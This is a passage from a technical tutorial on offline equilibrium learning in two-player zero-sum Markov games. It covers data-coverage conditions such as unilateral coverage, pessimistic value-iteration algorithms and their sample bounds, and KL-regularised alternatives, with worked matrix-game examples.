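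- In $M_1$, Max's best response is $a_1$, which earns $1 - q/2$. Min's best response is $b_1$, which holds Max to $p/2$. The Nash gap is $1 - (p+q)/2$.
- In $M_2$, the best responses are $a_2$ and $b_2$, with payoffs of $(1+q)/2$ and $(1-p)/2$. The Nash gap is $(p+q)/2$.

The two gaps add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more, even with unlimited data. Choosing $p$ and $q$ at random does not help, because the expected gaps also add up to 1.

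The dataset shows exactly what each equilibrium earns, but not what a player would earn by deviating from it. This would matter less if the two players were a team with a shared reward, because the team could pick either recorded pair of actions and be sure of getting 0.5.

### Unilateral coverage

Cui and Du therefore require the dataset to cover some equilibrium $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ together with every pair of policies that results when one player deviates from it. The coefficient for this condition is

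$$C^* = \min_{(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)} \; \max_{h,s,a,b,\,\pi_1,\pi_2} \left\{ \frac{d_h^{\pi_1^*, \pi_2}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{D}(s,a,b)} , \; \frac{d_h^{\pi_1, \pi_2^*}(s,a,b)}{d_h^{D}(s,a,b)} \right\} ,$$

where the minimum is over all equilibria of the game. Unilateral coverage means that $C^*$ is finite. It is enough to check deterministic deviations, since a randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones.

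In a matrix game with a deterministic equilibrium, the dataset must contain the equilibrium's whole row and column. If each player has 100 actions, this is 199 of the 10,000 cells. If the equilibrium is mixed, the dataset must contain a full row for every action Max uses and a full column for every action Min uses. In rock–paper–scissors, this is all nine cells.

In games with several states, a deviation can lead to states that equilibrium play never visits. In the Open/Closed game, always holding never leads to Closed, but grabbing can, so the dataset must also contain records of Closed. The same game shows why the definition takes a minimum over equilibria. At $\gamma = 0.9$, player 1 holds in equilibrium, and player 2 may guard either always or half the time. If player 2 always guards, no deviation by one player pairs Grab with Rest, so a dataset with no record of that pair can still have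 a finite $C^*$.

To see why unilateral coverage is sufficient, consider a matrix game in which the dataset gives the exact payoff of every cell it contains. When choosing a policy for Max, the learner fills the missing cells with 0, the worst possible payoff. Max's equilibrium policy secures the value of the game even in this filled-in table, because it never leads to a missing cell. The best policy for the table secures at least as much, and does so in the true game too, where payoffs are never lower. The same argument applies to Min with the missing cells filled with 1, so the resulting policies have a gap of zero. With sampled data and several steps, Cui and Du's pessimistic version of value iteration has a gap that shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^*/n}$.

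Filling the missing cells with arbitrary guesses can fail. Suppose the true payoffs are 0.5 in every cell except $(a_2, b_2)$, which pays 0 and is missing from the data. A learner that guesses 1 for this cell may conclude that $(a_2, b_1)$ is an equilibrium, but Min could then switch to $b_2$ and reduce Max's payoff from 0.5 to 0. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) proves that fitting a model and solving it works under unilateral coverage if the game that the dataset represents has only one equilibrium.

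Unilateral coverage is also sufficient for general-sum games with any number of players, as Cui and Du showed in *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (2022), but computing the equilibrium in these games may be hard.

### What the lower bound rules out

The diagonal dataset for $M_1$ and $M_2$ lacks both players' deviations. Cui and Du proved that even one missing deviation can make learning impossible. Their proof uses two games that differ only in the cell $(a_2, b_1)$:

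$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The equilibrium is $(a_1, b_1)$ in the left game and $(a_2, b_2)$ in the right one. The logging policy chooses uniformly among the three cells on which the games agree, so the data lack exactly one deviation from each equilibrium. The missing deviation is Max's switch to $a_2$ in the left game and Min's switch to $b_1$ in the right one.

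Let the learner again output $a_1$ with probability $p$ and $b_1$ with probability $q$. Max's policy falls short of the game's value by $0.25(1-p)$ in the left game and by at least $0.25p$ in the right one. Min's policy lets Max exceed the value by at least $0.25(1-q)$ in the left game and by $0.25q$ in the right one. Each game's gap is the sum of these two losses. The gaps of the two games sum to at least 0.5, so one of them is at least 0.25. Cui and Du extend the result to any horizon by adding steps without rewards, and they also extend it to more actions and to turn-based games.

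For every algorithm, the theorem gives a game and a logging policy, with at most one deviation missing and all other ratios at most $2A + 2B$, on which the algorithm's gap is at least 0.25 regardless of sample size. But a dataset with a missing deviation can still reveal an equilibrium. Suppose the learner knows that rewards never exceed 1, and the records show that $a_1$ earns Max 1 against each of Min's actions. Then $a_1$ is optimal for Max, and every policy is optimal for Min, since Min cannot keep Max below 1. The learner finds an exact equilibrium without any data on Max's other actions, even though $C^*$ is infinite.

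Cui and Du call their condition minimal only in the sense that no weaker condition is enough. A condition that is neither weaker nor stronger might also work. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023) give a bound that can replace a poorly covered deviation with a better-covered one, adding the difference between what the two would earn. They show that their coverage requirement is never stricter than unilateral coverage, and that the two coincide in the worst case.

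### Comparing the coefficients

Uniform coverage requires the dataset to contain every state and pair of actions at every step. This makes learning possible in any game, but *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it rarely holds in practice.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, relax unilateral coverage slightly. In a discounted game, where $d$ stands for discounted frequencies, they replace each numerator in $C^*$ with

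$$\min\left\{ d^{\pi}(s,a,b), \; \frac{1}{S(A+B)} \right\} .$$

With this clipped coefficient, the amount of data required on a cell stops growing once the target policies visit it often enough. The unclipped $C^*$ is always at least as large as both $A$ and $B$. For example, Max can deviate to always playing any one of $A$ actions, and each of these actions must make up at least a fraction $1/C^*$ of the data. The clipped coefficient can be as small as $2AB/(S(A+B))$, which is 0.1 for 100 states and ten actions per player. Yan and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the clipped coefficient.

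Zhong and colleagues measure coverage in linear games, where the reward and the next-state probabilities are linear functions of a known feature vector $\phi(s,a,b)$. Their relative uncertainty is

$$\min_{(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)} \max\left\{ \sup_{\pi_2} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1^*, \pi_2} \sum_h \sqrt{\phi_h^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi_h} , \;\; \sup_{\pi_1} \mathbb{E}_{\pi_1, \pi_2^*} \sum_h \sqrt{\phi_h^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi_h} \right\},$$

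where $\Lambda_h$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over all records of step $h$. The square root is small when the records contain many feature vectors pointing in similar directions to $\phi_h$. If every cell has its own feature, the square root is simply $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ for a cell with $n$ records.

Suppose 100 records of a 2 × 2 game contain $(a_1,b_1)$ 60 times, $(a_1,b_2)$ 20 times, $(a_2,b_1)$ 15 times and $(a_2,b_2)$ 5 times. The coefficients depend on whether the game is $M_1$ or $M_2$.

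| Measure | If the game is $M_1$ | If the game is $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium only | 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7 | 1/0.05 = 20 |
| Unilateral, $C^*$ | 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 | 1/0.05 = 20 |
| Clipped unilateral | 0.25/0.15 ≈ 1.7 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 |
| Uniform | 1/0.05 = 20 | 1/0.05 = 20 |
| Relative uncertainty | 1/√16 = 0.25 | 1/√6 ≈ 0.41 |

These calculations use the observed frequencies in place of the logging probabilities. Cui and Du's paper on strategy-wise bonuses proves that when the dataset is large enough, the observed $C^*$ is very unlikely to be more than twice the true $C^*$.

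The sample bound of Yan and colleagues is proportional to the clipped coefficient. In this example, using $C^*$ instead would make the bound four times as large in either game. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, the four ratios would not change, but the relative uncertainty in $M_1$ would fall to 0.08, because relative uncertainty also depends on the amount of data.

For tabular games, *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) shows that unilateral coverage is equivalent to a type of relative-uncertainty condition. The two conditions can differ when features link the cells. In both $M_1$ and $M_2$, the payoff is the sum of a number that depends on Max's action and one that depends on Min's. If the learner knows this, any three cells determine the fourth, so relative uncertainty can become small even if one cell never appears in the data. The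 diagonal dataset is still not enough, because it reveals only the sum of the other two payoffs.

### An equilibrium nobody knows yet

One objection to unilateral coverage is that finding the value of $C^*$ requires knowing the equilibrium. In the table, the same 100 records have a $C^*$ of 6.7 or 20 depending on which game produced them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, call this problem the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum" and describe the assumption as conceptually circular. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* adds that a general-sum game may have many equilibria and that even one is hard to compute.

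The usual reply is that $C^*$ appears only in the analysis. Cui and Du's algorithm does not take it as an input, and its guarantee holds whenever $C^*$ is finite, even if its value is unknown. The single-player condition also refers to an unknown optimal policy. So the theorem is not circular, but nobody can compute $C^*$ from the records alone before deciding whether to rely on them, so that part of the objection is still correct.

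After learning, a pessimistic algorithm gives a lower bound on the payoff Max's policy guarantees and an upper bound on the payoff Min's policy allows, so the difference between them bounds the Nash gap. If $C^*$ is finite, this difference shrinks to zero as the data grow. For the diagonal dataset, filling the missing cells with 0 gives a game with value 0.25, and filling them with 1 gives a game with value 0.75. The learner can therefore guarantee a gap of at most 0.5, which is also the smallest gap any learner could guarantee from these data.

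Chen and Zhang instead propose covering a known reference policy and every deviation from it by one player. The reference can be the logging policy, and the learner can estimate the coefficient from the data. If the reference is each player's observed action frequencies in the 100 records above, the coefficient is 5 in both games, because Max chose $a_2$ in a fifth of the records.

This condition is sufficient only because the learner looks for the equilibrium of a different game. In that game, each player $i$ pays a penalty of

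$$\frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\big) ,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the player's policy has moved from the reference. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no action in an equilibrium of the penalised game is more than $e^{\eta}$ times as likely as in the reference. Data around the reference therefore also cover the deviations from this equilibrium.

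The guarantee becomes very weak if the goal is an equilibrium of the original game. If the reference is uniform over $A$ actions, a player may still be able to gain up to $(\ln A)/\eta$ in that game by deviating. With two players and ten actions each, reducing this bound to 0.1 requires an $\eta$ of about 23. The sample bound for $m$ players contains a factor of $e^{\eta m}$, which is then about $10^{20}$. The approach makes more sense when staying close to the reference is itself a goal, as when developers fine-tune language models on human feedback. Chen and Zhang's results also cover only one-step games.

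Other work on games with the same penalty still requires coverage around the unknown equilibrium. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) replaces the ratio of probabilities with a test of whether two payoff functions that are close on the data must also be close elsewhere. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) uses a similar condition for games with several steps. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (October 2026) studies games in which players have private information and assumes that the coefficient is finite for at least one equilibrium.

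A learner can also judge coverage around the policies it is considering. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in large games no dataset can fully cover any policy and all its deviations. Among solutions where players seem to gain little by deviating, its method prefers those for which the data make this more certain. *Rank Without an Oracle* (2026) uses offline logs to choose how complex a model of the players' interactions should be. Its guarantee concerns the solution it returns and deviations from that solution. These approaches avoid referring to an unknown equilibrium, but they do not guarantee that the dataset supports a good solution.

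### Which logs tend to qualify

One simple check does not require knowing the equilibrium. If $C^*$ is finite, then in every possible starting state, Max has at least one action that the logging policy sometimes plays against every one of Min's actions, and Min has at least one that it sometimes plays against every one of Max's. The diagonal dataset fails this check. Passing it does not guarantee that $C^*$ is finite, and Cui and Du's three-cell dataset passes.

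The check has to use pairs of actions. In the diagonal dataset, each player uses both actions equally often, so the records look well balanced when each player's actions are counted separately. But the players always coordinate, so the off-diagonal pairs never appear. Logs from players who follow a shared convention or signal can have the same defect.

Players who choose independently at random produce much better data. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, $K$ records are spread evenly over the nine cells of a 3 × 3 game. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, and the learned policies can be much better than the random ones that produced the data.

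In long games, how the players explore also matters. Suppose each player has two actions, and one state can be reached only if Max makes the unusual choice ten times in a row. If Max picks an action at random in 10% of steps and otherwise makes the usual choice, he reaches that state about once in $10^{13}$ episodes. If he instead plays entirely at random in 10% of episodes, he reaches it about once in 10,000. When one player explores for a whole episode while the other plays normally, the data also includes the kind of one-player deviations that $C^*$ requires.

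Logs of skilled play often don't reveal an equilibrium because skilled players rarely make the mistakes that would show why their usual actions are better. Suppose both players in $M_1$ play the equilibrium except for independent mistakes. If each makes a mistake 5% of the time, $C^*$ is about 21. At 0.1%, $C^*$ is about 1,000, and the sample bound is nearly 50 times larger. With no mistakes, $C^*$ is infinite. An equilibrium in which both players use all their actions is an exception, because playing it covers every pair of actions in the states it visits.

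Experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues also suggest that including weaker play in a dataset can help. They trained agents in four simulated environments, including the cooking game Overcooked, using comparisons between recorded episodes instead of observed rewards. Adding trivial episodes to expert demonstrations significantly improved performance, and including one-player deviations also helped. But their training method was designed for cooperative games, so these results are only indirect evidence about play against an opponent who exploits mistakes.

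## Pessimistic learning in two-player zero-sum games

The argument that unilateral coverage is sufficient relied on filling the missing cells of a payoff table with the worst possible payoff. Real datasets also contain cells with only a few records, whose averages may be far from the true payoffs. Pessimistic algorithms handle both missing and sparse cells by shifting every estimate in the unfavourable direction by a margin that shrinks as records accumulate. Because the unfavourable direction for Max is favourable for Min, the algorithms solve a separate game for each player, with estimates that are pessimistic for that player.

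### Two games from one dataset

In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) call their version Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration (PNVI). It works as follows for a game with $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

1. For each step, state and pair of actions, count the records $n_h(s,a,b)$. Estimate the reward $\hat r_h$ and the next-state probabilities $\hat P_h$ from the observed averages and frequencies.
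2. Choose a margin $\beta_h(s,a,b)$ that is very likely to exceed the estimation error. In the simplest version it is proportional to $H/\sqrt{n_h(s,a,b)}$.
3. Start from $\underline V_{H+1} = \overline V_{H+1} = 0$ and go backwards. In each state, build a lower and an upper payoff table:
$$\underline Q_h(s,a,b) = \max\Big\{\hat r_h + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)\, \underline V_{h+1}(s') - \beta_h,\; 0\Big\},$$
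$$\overline Q_h(s,a,b) = \min\Big\{\hat r_h + \sum_{s'} \hat P_h(s' \mid s,a,b)\, \overline V_{h+1}(s') + \beta_h,\; H-h+1\Big\}.$$
4. Solve both matrix games. Their values are $\underline V_h(s)$ and $\overline V_h(s)$, which the tables for step $h-1$ use.
5. Output Max's policy $\underline\mu$ from the lower game and Min's policy $\overline\nu$ from the upper game.

For a cell without records, the margin is larger than the range of payoffs, so the lower entry is 0 and the upper entry is $H-h+1$. The matrix games don't need exact solutions, because a solver error of at most $\epsilon/H$ in each game adds at most order $\epsilon$ to the final gap.

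The learner discards the other two policies. In the lower game, cells with few records look good to Min just because their margins are large, so Min's policy from that game might favor the cells the learner knows least about.

### Why the two values bound the Nash gap

Suppose the margins are valid, meaning that no estimation error in either table is larger than its margin. Let $V_h^{\underline\mu,*}(s)$ be the payoff that Max's policy earns from state $s$ at step $h$ when Min plays a best response. Then $\underline V_h(s) \le V_h^{\underline\mu,*}(s)$ for every state and step.

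The proof goes backwards. After the last step both sides are zero. Assume that the inequality holds at step $h+1$.

1. Since the margin is at least as large as the error, each lower entry is at most $r_h + \sum_{s'} P_h \underline V_{h+1}$, calculated with the true rewards and probabilities. Raising negative entries to 0 is harmless because true payoffs are never negative.
2. By assumption, that quantity is at most $r_h + \sum_{s'} P_h V_{h+1}^{\underline\mu,*}$. This is what Max is really guaranteed after the actions $a$ and $b$.
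3. The value $\underline V_h(s)$ is what $\underline\mu$ earns on average in the lower table against Min's most damaging action. In the true table every entry is at least as large, so $\underline\mu$ guarantees at least as much there.

Reversing the signs gives $\overline V_h(s) \ge V_h^{*,\overline\nu}(s)$, where the right side is the most Max can earn against $\overline\nu$. The Nash gap of the output is therefore

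$$V_1^{*,\overline\nu} - V_1^{\underline\mu,*} \;\le\; \overline V_1 - \underline V_1 .$$

The proof makes no assumption about coverage. A poor dataset makes the bound large, but it doesn't make it wrong.

### A dataset with a missing cell

Take the matrix game

$$M_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

again, with 10,000 samples of $(a_1,b_1)$, 400 each of $(a_1,b_2)$ and $(a_2,b_1)$, and none of $(a_2,b_2)$. Let the margin be $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.01 for the first cell and 0.05 for the next two, and suppose for simplicity that the sample averages equal the true payoffs. The lower and upper tables are

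$$\underline Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.49 & 0.95 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \overline Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.51 & 1 \\ 0.05 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the lower game, Max plays $a_1$ and secures 0.49. In the upper game, Min plays $b_1$ and holds Max to 0.51. The Nash gap is therefore at most 0.02, even though the dataset is missing one of the four cells. The missing cell does no harm because the players reach it only if both deviate. The true gap is zero, since $(a_1,b_1)$ is the equilibrium.

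Deleting the data for $(a_1,b_2)$ turns the 0.95 into a 0, so Min can hold Max to 0 in the lower game and the bound rises to 0.51 − 0 = 0.51. Deleting the data for $(a_2,b_1)$ instead turns the 0.05 into a 1, so Max can always get 1 in the upper game and the bound is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. In the first case, the true gap can be nearly as large as the bound. Every policy for Max is optimal in the lower game, so the solver may return $a_2$, which guarantees Max only 0 in $M_1$ and makes the true gap 0.5.

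The two deviations need only a few records. With four records each, their margins would be 0.5, the entries 0.95 and 0.05 would both become 0.5, and the bound would still be 0.02, because the deviations lose so much in this game that rough estimates are enough to rule them out. The observed concentrability coefficient $C^*$, however, would rise from 27 to about 2,500. Bounds stated in terms of $C^*$ have to hold for the hardest game with that coefficient, so they can be far looser than the bound the learner computes from the data.

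### How much data the bound needs

To see when the computed bound is small, let $\mu^*$ be Max's equilibrium policy. Since $\underline\mu$ is optimal in the lower game, it does at least as well there as $\mu^*$. Let $\nu_0$ be the policy for Min that picks, in each state, the action that is worst for $\mu^*$ in the lower table. A lower entry falls short of the truth by at most twice its margin, once for the estimation error and once for the subtraction. Adding up the shortfalls along an episode gives

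$$V_1^* - \underline V_1 \;\le\; 2\, \mathbb E_{\mu^*,\nu_0}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H \beta_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)\Big].$$

Only Min deviates from the equilibrium in this expression, so a dataset with unilateral coverage has records of everything that can happen. For a single step with margins of $1/\sqrt{n\,d^D}$, where $d^D$ is a cell's share of the dataset and $d$ is its probability under $(\mu^*,\nu_0)$,

$$\sum \frac{d}{\sqrt{n\, d^D}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C^*}{n}} \sum \sqrt{d} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{C^* k}{n}} ,$$

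where $k$ is the number of cells that $(\mu^*,\nu_0)$ can reach. The last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The published bounds differ mainly because of $k$. Cui and Du used Min's equilibrium policy from the lower game in place of $\nu_0$. That policy may mix all of Min's $B$ actions while $\mu^*$ mixes all of Max's $A$ actions, so $k$ can be as large as $SAB$ for $S$ states. They left open whether the factor $AB$ was necessary. Yan and colleagues introduced $\nu_0$, which is deterministic, so $k$ is at most $SA$. The same argument for Min gives $SB$, and together they give $S(A+B)$, which is smaller than $SAB$ by a factor of about $\min(A,B)$. With 100 actions per player, the factor multiplying $S$ falls from 10,000 to 200.

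The saving comes from the proof and requires no change in how the learner picks its policies. The same step improves the bound for the simplest version of PNVI. It saves nothing in turn-based games, because the equilibrium policies there are deterministic and $k$ is at most $S$.

### Sharper margins and data splitting

The margin $H/\sqrt n$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance and gives a margin of roughly

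$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{n}} + \frac{H}{n} ,$$

where Var is the variance of the next state's estimated value.

Suppose $M_1$ is the second step of a game. The first step has no rewards and always leads to the same state, and the dataset has 2,500 records of it. A Hoeffding margin of $1/\sqrt{2500} = 0.02$ on each side would raise the bound on the gap from 0.02 to 0.06. But the recorded next states are all the same, so the variance is zero and a Bernstein margin is only about $1/2500 = 0.0004$.

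Over a long game, the saving is a factor of $H$ in the number of episodes. A player's total reward is between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$, and the variances at the individual steps add up to no more than that. Hoeffding margins in effect allow for a variance of order $H^2$ at every step, or $H^3$ altogether.

Both inequalities assume that the values $\underline V_{h+1}$ don't depend on the records used to estimate $\hat P_h$. This assumption fails when the dataset consists of whole episodes, because the same episodes supply the data for step $h$ and the later steps. To restore independence, the simplest version of PNVI splits the episodes at random into $H$ equal parts and uses one part for each step. Each estimate then uses only $n/H$ episodes, so the number of episodes required grows by another factor of $H$.

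PNVI's full version recovers most of that loss by dividing the dataset into thirds.

1. The first third goes through the simple algorithm and yields rough reference values.
2. The second third estimates the average reference value of the next state. The reference values don't depend on this third, so every step can use all of it.
3. The last third, split by step, estimates how much the final values differ from the reference values. These differences are small, so fewer records are enough.

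Together with Bernstein margins, this reduces the requirement from $H^5$ to $H^3$. But the guarantee applies only with at least $C^*SABH^4$ episodes. For ten steps, 100 states, ten actions per player and $C^* = 20$, that is two billion episodes, and the bound on the gap is then about 0.3, ignoring constants and logarithms.

VI-LCB-Game, Yan and colleagues' algorithm for discounted games, uses all the data in one estimated model. It does not require data splitting or a minimum number of samples. Their proof handles the dependence between the computed values and the data by comparing those values with the values from an auxiliary model that leaves out certain records. The two sets of values are nearly equal, and the auxiliary values are independent of the omitted records.

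VI-LCB-Game repeatedly applies a pessimistic version of Shapley's operator until the error is below $1/N$ for $N$ samples. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and a billion samples, this takes 219 rounds for each of the two games. Bernstein margins could prevent convergence because they depend on the estimated values. Raising the estimated value of one next state raises the average, but it may also raise the variance, and the larger margin could then outweigh the gain. VI-LCB-Game avoids this by keeping the margin at or above a multiple of $1/((1-\gamma)n)$. The variance term determines the margin only when the variance is large, and the margin then grows too slowly to cancel the gain. The operator therefore remains monotone and a contraction, with exactly one fixed point.

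### Linear features

Estimating every cell separately is impossible if there are too many states. Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration (PMVI), from Zhong and colleagues, is designed for linear games, with feature vectors $\phi(s,a,b)$ of $d$ components. At each step it fits the lower values by regularised least squares, using $r + \underline V_{h+1}(s')$ as the target, and then does the same for the upper values. The margin is

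$$\kappa \sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi} ,$$

where the square root is the one in the relative uncertainty and $\kappa$ is proportional to $dH$ up to a logarithmic factor. The learner doesn't have to solve a matrix game for every possible state, only for those it encounters.

Given that each payoff in $M_1$ is the sum of one number for each player's action, a learner can estimate the unseen cell $(a_2,b_2)$ as 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. For the dataset above, the square root in the margin is about 0.07 for this cell and 0.05 for the two cells with 400 records each.

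If the dataset covers one-player deviations well in terms of the features, the gap after $K$ episodes is of order $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$. If it covers all directions in feature space, this improves to $dH^2/\sqrt K$. The number of states does not appear in either bound. But PMVI is a poor choice for games without useful features. Giving every cell its own feature makes $d$ equal to $SAB$, so the number of episodes required by the first bound grows as $(SAB)^3$. PMVI also lacks Bernstein margins, as Cui and Du point out.

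### The bounds compared

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. $C^*_{\mathrm{clip}}$ is the clipped coefficient, which is never larger than $C^*$.

| Algorithm | Kind of game | Data for a Nash gap of $\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| PNVI, Hoeffding margins | $H$ steps | $C^*SABH^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes |
| PNVI, Bernstein margins | $H$ steps | $C^*SABH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes |
| PNVI, Bernstein margins | $H$ steps, turn-based | $C^*SH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes |
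| PMVI | $H$ steps, linear features | $d^3H^4/\epsilon^2$ episodes |
| VI-LCB-Game | Discounted | $C^*_{\mathrm{clip}}S(A+B)/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$ transitions |

An episode contains $H$ transitions, so $H^3$ episodes contain $H^4$ transitions. This has an extra factor of $H$ compared with the discounted case because a finite-horizon game may have different rewards and transition probabilities at every step, and the learner has to estimate them all.

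For 100 states, ten actions per player, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a clipped coefficient of 5, the bound for VI-LCB-Game is a billion transitions for a gap of 0.1, where values go up to 10. At about the same time, Cui and Du developed an algorithm based on strategy-wise bonuses. Its sample bound also replaces $AB$ with $A+B$, but has one more factor of $H$ than the bound for the Bernstein version of PNVI.

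The lower bound of $C^*SH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes for Markov decision processes also applies to games, and PNVI matches it in turn-based games. PNVI is also optimal when the dataset covers every cell. It then needs $H^3/(d_{\min}\epsilon^2)$ episodes, where $d_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest cell.

For simultaneous moves, Yan and colleagues proved that some games require at least

$$\frac{C^*_{\mathrm{clip}}\, S(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3 \epsilon^2 \log(A+B)}$$

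transitions, up to a constant, whatever the algorithm. Their proof hides a string of $\max(A,B)$ bits in the game. With too little data, no method can reliably recover the individual bits, and this uncertainty forces a Nash gap. The bound matches their algorithm's up to logarithmic factors. It requires $\epsilon$ to be below a constant times $1/((1-\gamma)\log(A+B))$, which is slightly less than the full range, and in the journal version Yan and colleagues describe their result as optimal "for a broad regime of interest".

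The lower bound for linear games is less tight. Zhong and colleagues showed that for every algorithm, there is a game and a dataset for which the expected gap is at least a constant times the relative uncertainty. PMVI's upper bound is $4\kappa$ times the relative uncertainty, so the two bounds differ by a factor of order $dH$.

All of these results concern the hardest games. A theory that also explained why $M_1$ needs so few records of its deviations would need a measure of how clearly a game's equilibrium stands out. Yan and colleagues explain why this is difficult to measure. For a single player, one can use the difference between the best policy and the next best. But a zero-sum game may have many equilibria, and they usually involve randomisation, so there is no obvious next-best policy to compare with.

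### Learning without margins

Several papers from 2026 use a KL penalty instead of margins. The penalty applies at every step, with weight $1/\eta$, and discourages players from departing from a reference policy. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* gives two algorithms for this setting.

Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium (ROSE) works backwards through the steps, fits the values by least squares and solves the penalised matrix game in each state. Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent (SOS-MD) replaces the exact solution with $T$ rounds of self-play. In each round, both players shift probability towards actions that do well against the opponent's current policy, while the penalty pulls their policies back towards the reference. The updates get smaller each round, so the final policies can be used without averaging. Stopping after $T$ rounds adds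 an error of order $1/\sqrt T$.

The attraction of the penalty is a faster rate. Pessimistic proofs bound the gap by the size of the margins, which shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. With the penalty, a player's best response is

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi^{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{\eta Q(a)} ,$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$. A small error in $Q$ therefore changes the policy only slightly. Near the optimum, a small change of policy costs an amount proportional to its square. If the payoff error is of order $1/\sqrt n$, the loss is of order $1/n$.

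For example, suppose a player chooses between two equally good actions with a uniform reference and $\eta = 1$. If the learner overestimates one of them by 0.1, it picks that action with probability 0.525 and loses about 0.00125. If the error is 0.01, the loss is a hundred times smaller. Without the penalty, the learner would always pick the action that looks better, so if that action were worse by 0.09, an error of 0.1 would make it lose 0.09.

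*Beyond Pessimism* proves the $1/n$ rate for one-step games. Chen and Zhang apply the same idea to general-sum games. For games with several steps, the stated error bound for ROSE is of order

$$\frac{(\eta H^5 + \eta^3 H^9)\, C_{\mathrm{uni}}}{n} ,$$

where $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ measures unilateral coverage and a logarithmic factor is left out. But the theorem requires

$$\eta \le \frac{1}{4H^2\big(1 + \eta^{-1}\ln(1/\alpha)\big)} ,$$

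where $\alpha$ is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. Multiplying out gives $\eta + \ln(1/\alpha) \le 1/(4H^2)$. If the reference ever mixes two or more actions, $\alpha$ is at most 1/2 and the left side is above 0.69, while the right side is never more than 0.25. The only reference policies that satisfy the condition are deterministic, and the penalty then forces players to copy them exactly. The guarantee for SOS-MD uses the same condition. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't establish a $1/n$ rate for any game of this kind in which there is something to learn, although a different proof might.

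### What the penalised equilibrium means for the original game

The $1/n$ rate depends on the penalty, so it also applies to a different gap, which is what a player could gain in the penalised game, with the penalties included.

In $M_1$, each player's better action is worth 0.5 more than the other, whatever the opponent does. With a uniform reference, each player in the penalised equilibrium picks the better action with probability $1/(1+e^{-\eta/2})$. For $\eta = 1$, this probability is 0.62 and the pair of policies has a Nash gap of 0.38 in the original game. More data would not reduce that gap. Raising $\eta$ to 10 reduces it to 0.007, because $M_1$ has a clear equilibrium. Over $H$ steps, the earlier bound of $(\ln A)/\eta$ on a player's possible gain in the original game becomes $H(\ln A)/\eta$.

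Making that gain smaller than $\epsilon$ can therefore require an $\eta$ of order $1/\epsilon$. If the error in the penalised game were proportional to $\eta/n$, reducing it to $\epsilon$ would then take about $1/\epsilon^2$ records, as many as pessimistic algorithms need. An error proportional to $\eta^3/n$, like the second term in the bound for ROSE, would require about $1/\epsilon^4$ records. So the faster rate does not necessarily help someone who wants an equilibrium of the original game.

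The penalised game can also require more coverage, because its equilibrium uses every action that the reference uses. In $M_1$ with a uniform reference, one-player deviations from this equilibrium reach all four cells, including $(a_2,b_2)$. The dataset with the missing cell, which gave a bound of 0.02 with pessimism, therefore fails the coverage condition for the penalised game unless the learner knows how the payoffs are related.

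### Ways the guarantee fails

The bound $\overline V_1 - \underline V_1$ is guaranteed only if the margins are at least as large as the estimation errors. The margin of $1/\sqrt n$ in the worked example was too small. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the error in a given cell exceeds $1/\sqrt n$ at most 27% of the time. For 99% confidence in all three observed cells at once, the margin has to be about $1.8/\sqrt n$, which raises the bound from 0.02 to 0.036.

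Margins matter more as the number of cells grows, because the learner favors whichever estimates happen to be too high. Suppose Max has 100 actions that each win half the time, and the dataset has four records of each. About six of the actions will have won all four times. A learner without margins would pick one of these and report a value of 1, twice the true value.

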